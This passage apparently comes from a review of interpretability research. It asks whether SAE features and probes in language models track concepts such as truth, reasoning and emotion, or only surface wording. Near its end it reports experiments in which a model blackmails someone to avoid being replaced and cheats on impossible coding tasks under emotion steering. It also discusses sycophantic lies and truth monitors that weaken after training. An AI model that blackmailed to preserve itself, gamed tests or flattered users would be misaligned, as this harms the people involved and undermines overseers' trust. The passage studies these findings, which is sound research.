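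The mismatch arises partly because the extra training changes only the SAE, not the model it describes. The encoder can learn to give French and English activations similar descriptions even if the model's later layers use them differently, so high similarity may reflect the SAE's training. Low divergence is also ambiguous by itself, because swapping a feature that has no effect on the output would produce it too. Strong evidence for a shared state therefore requires showing that changing the feature affects the answer, but replacing its value with the value from another language does not.

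### Adding an adjective

If each active feature stood for one property of the thing described, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate some new features without changing the ones for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They put the phrases in the sentence "This is a …" and compared the features active on the noun itself.

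Between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original features typically became inactive. The losses grew with more adjectives and were often larger in deeper layers. The general pattern was the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An adjective can therefore change as large a share of the active features as switching from Serbian to Russian did in Karne's study (about a third), though the two studies measured features at different tokens and used different SAEs.

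Some of these losses are less serious than they look. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the same noun, so the model may already have used them. Bolik and colleagues also found that about 80 per cent of these features had values close to the activity threshold, rather than strongly negative ones, at the layer where they were lost. A list of active features doesn't show how strongly each one is active, so a small change in the activations can look like a large change in the set.

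Feature absorption, where a feature for yellow tools replaces a more general one for tools, might explain other losses but probably isn't the main cause. Bolik and colleagues found much the same pattern in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. They also trained SAEs on artificial data made by adding known directions together. When they added a new feature, sufficiently large SAEs kept nearly all the original ones. SAEs can therefore represent a simple sum of properties, so real models may not build "yellow shovel" that way.

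The test adds information rather than restating it, and Bolik and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to paraphrases. The test still matters for a fear feature, because "She was terrified" and "The young French violinist was quietly terrified" both describe someone who is afraid. A feature that is active on the first sentence but inactive on the second is not invariant to added detail, even if it stays active when the first is translated into 20 languages.

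### The same task in different formats

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, up →", it will usually continue with "down". Earlier researchers found that they could summarise such a task in a function vector, a list of numbers that makes the model perform the task when added to its activations. They build the vector from the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.

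A function vector for opposites makes a model produce opposites, but it may not be the model's concept of an opposite. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from different formats, including open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors for one concept were nearly perpendicular across formats, and they clustered by format instead of by concept.

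The researchers then used a different method to choose attention heads, selecting those that produced similar outputs for prompts about the same concept even when the formats differed. They combined these heads into what they call concept vectors, which were more stable across formats. The two kinds of vector came from similar layers but mostly different heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that language models do have abstract representations of concepts, but that other representations drive performance when a model learns a task from examples.

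The concept vectors are stable partly because the researchers selected the heads for consistency. The more informative findings are that such heads exist at all and that they overlap so little with the heads that most affect the answer. A probe for "opposite" could work in every format by reading the consistent heads, while the model answered each type of question mainly through the influential ones.

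This resembles the pedestrian who has a separate habit for each kind of emergency, but it doesn't quite establish separate habits because the formats also require different actions. The model has to write "cold" to answer an open-ended question, but it may have to write "B" to answer a multiple-choice one. A vector that drives the answer could differ between formats because it includes how to respond, even if the model used a shared state for the concept earlier. Researchers could test this by removing the shared state and checking whether the model still finds opposites in both formats.

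### Pictures and captions

A picture and a word have even less surface in common than a sentence and its translation. Some human brain cells responded both to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name, which suggested that one unit might track a person across media. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported something similar in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". But the neuron was in the part of CLIP that processes images, so the word reached it as a picture of letters. CLIP processes text in a separate part, and only comparing the two parts can show whether a picture and a caption activate the same feature.

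When researchers applied SAEs to models of this kind, most of the features they found were active only on images or only on text. The two media also occupy separate regions of the models' shared space, a pattern known as the modality gap. This might suggest that the models have few features common to both. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that ordinary SAEs often miss the shared features, and propose a test that a shared feature should pass. Its energy, meaning the average of its squared activation, should be the same in both media:

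average of z² over images = average of z² over texts

Suppose a rabbit feature has an activation of 2 on one image in 50 and is otherwise inactive. Its energy in images is 4/50, or 0.08. If it also has an activation of 2 on one caption in 50, it passes. If its activation on those captions is only 0.5, its energy in text is 0.005 and it fails.

Equal energy in images and text is weak evidence by itself that a feature tracks one concept. A feature that was active on pictures of rabbits and on captions about trains would pass the test if the two were equally common. A feature that does track one concept can also fail. If half of all photographs show the sky but only one caption in 50 mentions it, an ideal sky feature will have 25 times as much energy in images as in text. The test works best when the same things appear equally often in the images and the text.

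Dhimoïla and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their SAE on images paired with their own captions. The training gives a small bonus to features that are active on both an image and its caption. As with the SAE trained to make languages look alike, this bonus could create the similarity that the tool is supposed to find. To check, the researchers made artificial data with known concepts. When the concepts were the same in both media, the new SAE matched their activity better than an ordinary one (a score of 0.52 against 0.29, where higher is better). When the concepts differed between media, both SAEs scored about 0.82, so the bonus hadn't made the new one produce false shared features.

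They then applied the method to six models, including several versions of CLIP. A relatively small group of features active in both media accounted for all of the match between images and captions. The features active in only one medium accounted for the modality gap. Removing these single-medium features closed the gap without making the models worse at matching images to text. This is better evidence than similarity alone that the models rely on the shared features for this task.

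The training of these models also directly encourages such sharing, since it moves the representations of each image and its caption closer together. Llama and Gemma have no such training step for a sentence and its translation, so the features they share between languages must come from learning to predict text. That makes this sharing more surprising than the sharing between images and text.

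## Do features for truth and reasoning follow them, or the wording?

A feature that separates true statements from false ones on every subject could still be tracking wording, because true statements are more likely to appear in a model's training text and the names in them tend to occur together. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" make a good test because they differ by one word and nothing in their form shows which is true. Sydney probably appears alongside Australia more often than Canberra does, so a feature that tracked only how often the names occur together would probably favor the false sentence.

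### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe in the same way as the probe for fear, but on true and false statements. They usually read the activations at the last token, where the network has processed the whole statement. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write out the quantity that training then makes small:

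average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + c))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A true statement with a score w · h + c of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum before averaging, while one with a score of −2 adds about 2.13. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

The term "truth probe" covers two kinds of probe. In some studies, the network reads finished statements, each labeled as true or false. Azizian and colleagues instead have the network answer questions, and they label each answer as right or wrong. The second kind of probe may detect signs of the network's uncertainty, which is different from detecting that a statement is false.

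A probe can't separate true statements from false ones by itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements about animals, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers gave the same network random weights, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. So the network's training puts something in the activations that separates true from false, although it could still be a surface cue.

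### Statements with "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that a small neural network (a probe) could use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, even on subjects missing from the probe's training set. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated versions of the statements, and the probes failed. Azizian and colleagues estimated the loss of accuracy at roughly 20 per cent.

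A probe trained to detect truth could instead learn to detect names that belong together. This cue gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", but the wrong one for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though its names belong together. If the training set has no negated statements, the cue matches truth on every example, and a probe that learned the cue will rank false negated statements above true ones.

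Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negated statements to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for the 70-billion-parameter version and all six for that larger model after instruction tuning. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that ranked 51 per cent of true-false pairs correctly would pass.

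The old probe may have failed on statements with "not" because the activations contain no information about whether those statements are true, or because the information is in a form the probe can't detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe on negated statements and found no loss of accuracy, so the information was there. But the new probe may use a different direction from the old one, so this result doesn't show that the network has one shared state for statements with and without "not".

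### Typos, Yoda and translation

Haller and colleagues applied the same method to changes that don't affect whether a statement is true. They added one to five typos, or inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters. They also reordered sentences to put the end first, as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate.

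They also measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is higher for text that a model predicts less well. If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the sentence has a perplexity of 20. Haller and colleagues checked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that statements with higher perplexity tended to share fewer word sequences with that text (a correlation of −0.69).

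On the original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. Scores fell from there as perplexity rose. On a set of simple true and false statements, the slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a non-linear one and −0.64 for a method that prompts the model to label the statement correct or incorrect. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the slope for the non-linear probe was −1.76. Slopes varied more widely across other models. Gemma 3 4B had a slope of −0.07 on the simple statements and a positive slope on MMLU, while the largest Llama had slopes of −1.53 on the simple statements and −5.30 on MMLU.

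These slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't fall outside the range −1 to 1, so the numbers must be on some other scale. They are more useful for comparing conditions within the study than for measuring how much a model has lost. Even so, the fall was just as steep for the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in their normal form.

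Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. Translation only partly fits this conclusion, because it lowered the probe scores sharply without making the statements less probable under the model. Some of the drop may also have a simpler cause. A typo in a name can obscure which city a statement is about, leaving the model no definite truth value to represent. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process garbled text, the truth may have been readable in a later layer. However, the models' own answers about whether the altered statements were true also got worse, so the loss wasn't limited to the probes.

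### Seven tasks, seven directions?

Azizian and colleagues kept the wording normal but changed the task. They trained a probe for each of seven datasets, including trivia, biology questions and school mathematics, and tested each probe on the other six. Probes for similar trivia datasets worked on each other's data, but most other pairings of probe and dataset did badly. A probe trained on all the tasks except one did much worse on the omitted task than a probe trained for it.

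The researchers then compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes for two trivia datasets had one above 0.7. When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the network's 3,584 activations, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of the activations they used.

The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates the difference. Random directions in a space of that size have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of, say, 0.4 would be strong evidence of something shared. The labels may also explain part of the difference. Wrong answers to trivia questions usually come from poor recall, while wrong answers to sums usually come from mistakes in the working. Signs of these two problems could well appear in different places in a network, even if it had one state for "this statement is false".

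### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain why some studies find a general truth direction and others don't. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water)
- logical (what follows if A implies B and B implies C)
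- fictional (who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*)
- ethical (descriptions of decent and indecent behaviour)

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one dataset scored above 0.95 on new examples from it. Probes trained on one of the five kinds also worked well on the other four. This is much better evidence of a shared direction than success within one kind, since a cue in statements about triangles is unlikely to appear in statements about Frodo. But a language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that its false statements may share a subtle pattern that its true ones lack.

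The probes failed on two kinds of lie. One was sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, close to guessing. The network may mark sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. Or some of the switched answers may not have been lies, since a person might sincerely change their mind after hearing from someone with a doctorate in the subject.

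For the other kind of lie, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies here because the user expects false ones, so the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, far enough below 0.5 to show that it had partly learned to detect literal falsehood. Probes trained on ordinary truth tracked neither literal truth nor honesty in the pretend liar's statements. They scored about 0.55, whereas a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for honesty near 1.

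Yet when Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as a probe trained only on that domain. "Honest by the researchers' definition" would be a more accurate label for this direction than "true". It can't be tracking literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher in most of the data and false ones higher when the model plays a liar.

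### How general and local directions can coexist

A probe that works everywhere may seem to contradict the failures of probes trained on one domain, but simple arithmetic shows that both can happen. Suppose a network has only two activations, and they take these values:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| True, domain A | 1 | 2 |
| False, domain A | −1 | −2 |
| True, domain B | 1 | −2 |
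| False, domain B | −1 | 2 |

One simple probe uses the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones as its weights. Trained on A, it gets the weights (2, 4). It scores a true statement in B at 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and a false one at 6, so it ranks B backwards. Trained on B, it gets the weights (2, −4), and the cosine between the two sets of weights is −0.6. Trained on A and B together, it gets the weights (2, 0) and separates true from false in both. The first activation is a general truth direction, but the probes trained on one domain gave more weight to the second activation because its domain-specific signal was stronger.

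Neither poor transfer nor a low cosine rules out a general direction. Ying and colleagues propose that networks have directions at every level, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. They looked for these directions by applying iterative null space projection, the erasure method that Harding criticised, to all domains together and keeping the direction of each successive probe. The first direction classified 85 to 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also did well. After removing the general directions and some that only certain domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. If several perpendicular directions separate honest from dishonest statements, it makes little sense to call any one of them *the* truth direction.

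They also report that a version of cosine similarity predicts almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset will do on another (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The formula is

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test data, a table of how the activations vary together. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary. The new measure ignores those, which is a reason to distrust low ordinary cosines like the ones Azizian and colleagues found. But the formula is also just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe does very well on a dataset and another gives similar scores, the other will do well too, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks.

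### Does the network use the general direction?

Training on every domain can also produce a direction that the network doesn't use. In a variant of the example, the network encodes truth only in the first activation for domain A and only in the second for domain B, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The joint probe learns the weights (1, 1), the sum of the two domains' separate directions, and classifies everything correctly, although neither activation encodes truth in both domains.

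Testing the joint probe on a third domain would expose this. If that domain used a third activation, the probe would score every statement in it 0, while a direction that the domains really shared should still work. Azizian and colleagues' test on a task left out of training therefore matters more than success on the tasks used in training. Their joint probe did nearly as well on each task as the probe for that task, much as in the later study. It also did about as well as the sum of the separate probes, as the second example predicts.

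Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transfer well to the others, which suggests a shared direction. There is no such transfer for sycophancy or the pretend liar, so the joint probe might only have added local directions to the shared one.

Ying and colleagues tested whether a smaller Llama uses these directions by steering it on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with local directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering with the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test favoured the local directions because most of them came from data resembling factual questions. The results don't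 support the idea that the network relies on a general truth direction when it recalls facts, though it could still use one for something else, such as controlling whether it lies. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of local ones that is useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

Training can also change how the directions relate. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. A monitor tested on one version of a model may therefore work less well on the next.

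### Features that respond to "wait"

Reasoning has more obvious verbal cues than truth. Models that write out their reasoning use words like "wait", "but" and "let's" far more than ordinary text does. Several groups have looked for reasoning features in SAEs by comparing feature activity on written reasoning and other text, but this comparison can't show whether a feature tracks reasoning or just these words.

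Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features chosen in this way. They worked with six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and source of reasoning text. For each feature they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average activation on reasoning and on ordinary web text, divided by the typical spread. An average of 1.2 on one and 0.4 on the other, with a spread of 1, gives 0.8, which counts as a large effect. They kept the 100 features with the highest values and tested each as follows:

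1. Find the words and short phrases in the reasoning text on which the feature is most active.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary text, for example three words at the start or two phrases at random places.
3. Calculate Cohen's d again, this time between the ordinary text with and without the insertions.

The table shows how many of the 100 features fell into each group when the reasoning came from mathematics problems. The first two rows show the extremes among the main experiments in the number of features with large effects, and the third shows a model that its developers trained to reason.

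| Model and layer | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all the combinations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded to the inserted words. These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which makes a response easier to find. Even so, the average effect of inserting a few words (0.52 to 1.47) was about as large as the average difference between reasoning and ordinary text used to select the features in the main experiments (0.68 to 1.04).

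### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded to the insertions. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of text that activated each feature and asked it to guess the pattern. The model then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that it should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 features passed this test of whether they track reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

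The result of 0 out of 248 is less damaging than it sounds. A feature that was right 99 times in 100 could still fail, because an opponent with ten rounds and a view of the feature's activity would probably find the exceptions. The test shows that no feature was perfectly invariant and selective, but it doesn't measure how often each one was wrong on text not designed to fool it. Gemini also made the final decision about each feature.

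Ma and colleagues' steering test does little to show whether the features track reasoning or wording. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the changes in its test scores as minimal or harmful. One drop was large, with accuracy on a set of science questions falling from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. The steering evidently disrupted the model, but amplifying either a reasoning feature or a feature for the word "wait" could do that.

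It is also unclear whether a reasoning feature should respond to reasoning in the text or to the network's own reasoning. A network can process the words of an argument without reasoning itself, just as a person can read a proof without following it. All of these tests change the text that the network reads, so they can show at most whether a feature tracks reasoning in the text. A feature for the network's own reasoning might not activate when the network only reads someone else's.

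### Why an autoencoder might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick out cue words. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning are

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread over many other directions. If the SAE has one feature for each direction and the directions are perpendicular, its penalty on activity shrinks every feature's value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than that to zero.

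Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the varying part also has a typical total strength of 1, but spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.6, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every value, leaving the cue at 0.7. A value in one of the other directions stays nonzero only if it is more than three times its usual size, and by Ma and colleagues' theorem, at most 0.3 per cent of the varying part's squared strength remains on average. The SAE therefore represents the text almost entirely by its cue, even though the two parts were equally strong at the start.

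The theorem shows how an SAE can miss a behaviour that a network represents in a scattered way. But it assumes that pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If the network had one shared state for changing course after a mistake, that state would be another stable direction, and the penalty would leave it largely intact. So the theorem explains why SAEs would find cues if reasoning has no shared state, but it can't be evidence that no such state exists.

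### A census of features

Reasoning features might be a bad case. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, estimated how many SAE features track concepts at all. They drew 1,000 features at random from each of several SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B, every one of which had 65,536. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents on which the feature was strongly active. It then put the feature in one of three groups:

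- **Concept:** one idea or function explains at least six of the ten passages, and no surface rule is enough by itself.
- **Surface rule:** a rule about form explains at least eight, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase, a name, punctuation or the spelling of computer code.
- **No rule:** nothing reusable covers six.

In a standard SAE, which describes one token at a time, 17.2 per cent of features counted as concepts. Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and the share in the best of these was 34.8 per cent. With 1,000 features, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, so the difference is real by this measure. The other 83 per cent of features in the standard SAE include some with no clear pattern as well as those that follow a surface rule.

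The measure is weaker than the sample. One model made all the judgments, and a different judge might classify some features differently. The rubric treats names as surface patterns, for example, so a feature for a single person could count as a surface rule even if it responded to every way of referring to them. The judge also saw only passages that strongly activated a feature. As the illusion in BERT showed, the top sentences for a random direction often share a theme too. A feature can therefore pass the census even if it is not selective, or not invariant to translation or rewording. The comparison between SAEs is more reliable than either percentage, because the judge applied the same rubric without knowing which SAE a feature came from.

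### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues also followed up the word-insertion study. They point out that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but involves no backtracking. They had a language model write passages for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and chose one feature for each kind in each SAE. Then they tested the features on two new sets of passages. One set kept the reasoning but removed the usual words, and the other kept words that had activated the standard features but removed the reasoning.

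The passage-level SAE's feature detected 66 per cent of the passages that contained backtracking without the usual words for it. The features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent.

The overall score averages how often a feature detects reasoning without the words and how often it ignores the words without the reasoning. A feature that never activated would score 50 per cent. Across the five kinds of reasoning, the standard SAE scored 46.6 per cent and another token-level SAE scored 25.9. Doubling the score and subtracting 100 gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. This difference is −48 for the second SAE, so its features were active far more often on the words without the reasoning than on the reasoning without the words. A group of passage-level SAEs scored between 59.2 and 64.0, a difference of 18 to 28 points.

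These results support Ma and colleagues' doubts about token-level features, but they also suggest that the problem lies partly in the token-level SAEs. The activations still contained information about backtracking without its usual words, and the passage-level SAEs could detect it. However, the comparison was biased towards the passage-level SAEs, because the words that Wang and colleagues removed or kept were ones that activated the token-level features. Passages designed around what activates the passage-level features might have exposed other kinds of cues. The researchers also compute the average over a passage themselves, so a feature of that average needn't correspond to any single state that the network uses while processing the text.

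## Do emotion features respond to the emotion whatever brings it about?

An intruder, an overdose and a missed exam can all frighten someone, though descriptions of them may share hardly any words. Sofroniew and colleagues, who found the direction for "afraid" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined whether the model treats such causes alike.

### Building a vector from stories

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence, for 205,200 stories in all. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through what the character did, said, thought and physically felt. This should prevent the problem Keeman found in common text collections, where every fearful text contains fear words.

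The researchers ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then made two subtractions:

v = average for this emotion − average for all 171 emotions

v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

The first step removes whatever the stories have in common, including their topics, because the stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics. The second step removes directions unrelated to emotion. Each p is a direction of length 1 along which the activations vary a lot in emotionless dialogues, and the researchers used enough of these directions to cover half of the variation. The result, v′, is the "emotion vector". For example, if v were (3, 4) and the only p were (1, 0), v′ would be (0, 4). The main findings also held without the second step.

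Neither subtraction removes a cue that accompanies one emotion more than others. In the published samples, characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five stories about nervousness, one story about guilt and one about desperation, but in none about calm or pride. A vector for "nervous" could therefore partly represent sweaty palms.

### Changing the words and changing the danger

In one test, twelve messages from users each suggested an emotion without naming it. One user had received an eviction notice ("desperate"), and another had watched a coworker take credit for their project ("angry"). The researchers compared the vectors for the twelve emotions with the model's activations at the last token before its reply. Each vector tended to be most similar to the activations for the message that suggested its emotion.

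This is mainly a test of invariance, because the emotion is present without its usual words. It also tests selectivity a little, since the "angry" vector should be less active on the eviction notice. But there was only one message per emotion, and some contained other emotional language, such as "I want to scream". All twelve messages activated the "loving" vector, although only one was about love. The vectors may partly reflect the kindness of the reply the model was about to write.

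The prompts about Tylenol test selectivity by changing only the dose of the painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active, whereas a feature that followed the wording would have responded equally to all the prompts. A feature for large numbers would also pass this test, but it should fail on prompts where a larger number is good news.

In another version, the user feels great and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user isn't afraid, so the vector seems to track the danger rather than the user's fear. "Alarming situation" might be a better label than "terrified".

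Negation provides a more direct test of whether the vectors follow emotion words. The researchers compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were *not* feeling it. In early layers, the matching vector was similarly active on the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity had fallen almost to zero in the negated case.

### Activity in ordinary text and conversations

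Sofroniew and colleagues also searched a large collection of documents for the passages that most activated each vector, and these illustrated the vector's emotion. This is evidence of selectivity, but only where the vector is most active.

They then ranked more than 6,000 transcripts of the model's behaviour in evaluations and read the fifty that most activated each vector. The "surprised" vector became active when a user referred to an attachment that wasn't there. "Angry" was active while the model considered a request to increase spending by young, low-income players of a game with gambling-like features. "Desperate" became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

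These triggers are very different from the family quarrels and lost heirlooms in the stories, which suggests a good deal of invariance to what causes the emotion. But the researchers found these cases by looking for high activity, so we can't use them to estimate how often the vectors fail to respond. The cases also don't settle whether the vectors' labels are accurate. The researchers suggest that the "surprised" vector might respond whenever an assumption turns out to be wrong.

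### Whose emotion is it?

A user may be terrified while the assistant stays calm. To see whose emotion the vectors follow, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Their activity during the reply correlated much more strongly with their activity just before it (r = 0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). So the same vector can follow the user's emotion at the end of the user's message and the assistant's emotion just before the reply.

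The researchers next had a model write dialogues between a human and an assistant, with each speaker's emotion chosen separately. From these they built four kinds of vector, one for each combination of whose turn it was and whose emotion they were measuring. The vectors for the human's fear on the human's turn and the assistant's fear on the assistant's turn were very similar. The two kinds of vector for the fear of the person whose turn it wasn't were also similar to each other, but nearly perpendicular to the first two. The pattern was the same when the speakers were called Person 1 and Person 2.

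Claude therefore seems to have at least two states for fear in a conversation, one for the person speaking and one for the person being spoken to. Neither depends on whether the speaker is a user, the assistant or an invented character, but each is specific to one of the two roles. Whether this counts against a single shared state depends on the concept, since one state covers "the person now speaking is afraid" but the model splits "someone is afraid" between two. The vectors built from stories are closer to those for the present speaker, so a monitor that used the story vectors might miss some of the fear of the person being spoken to.

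Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an internal state that marks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even while the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, where guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. The probe was right 76 per cent of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39 per cent when the speaker discussed a neutral topic. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues it was trained on. They conclude that if the model keeps such a lasting state, it either stores the state in a form that a linear probe can't detect or retrieves it from earlier text when needed.

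### Steering preferences and behaviour

These results are all correlations, so the researchers also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (r = 0.71). The "hostile" vector had the opposite relationship (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read some of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to change it more (r = 0.85).

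This experiment used strong steering, adding a vector half as long as the model's typical activations. At that strength, the model sometimes lost track of what the activity was. At a somewhat lower strength, steering with the "blissful" vector made it describe defrauding elderly people as "delightful and heartwarming". The model may therefore have preferred steered activities partly because it had misread them.

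Much weaker steering, at a twentieth of the typical length, was enough to change behaviour. In a simulated office, an early version of the model could use somebody's secret to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed that person in 22 per cent of runs without steering, 72 per cent when steered towards "desperate" and 66 per cent when steered away from "calm". Steering the opposite way with either vector reduced the rate to zero.

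In another set of tests, the model had to write programs whose requirements no honest solution could meet. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered away from "desperate" by a tenth of the typical length, and about 70 per cent of the time when steered towards it by the same amount. In one example, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat even though its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

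The steering results add evidence that the same state has related effects in settings with little text in common. The effects are also fairly specific to the vector. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model or making its state more negative. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model revealed the secret to everyone instead of using it as a threat.

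But the "desperate" vector might have increased blackmail and cheating because it partly meant "break the rules to get what you want". Two of the five sample stories for "desperate" are about breaking rules. In one, a man approaches a woman after a warning that he would be arrested for it. In the other, a man sends himself copies of his research after his employer has moved him off the project. Comparing the vector with one from stories about desperate people who obey the rules would help to separate the effect of desperation from that of rule-breaking.

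Steering also doesn't show that the state works the same way when different events activate it, because the researcher sets the activity directly. A stricter test would be an interchange intervention using values copied from messages about an eviction and about running out of tokens.

### Reproductions on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude's activations, so other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models they can download. These reproductions are informal. They include a workshop paper and a project page, and a coding assistant wrote the program for one of the reproductions.

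In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the early experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The vector for the implied emotion ranked first for 9 of 12 messages, where guessing would average one. When only a number in the prompt changed, the vectors moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases, though these cases are not independent because they come from six prompts with four emotions each. The link between vectors and preferences also held, and "hostile" again had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.71).

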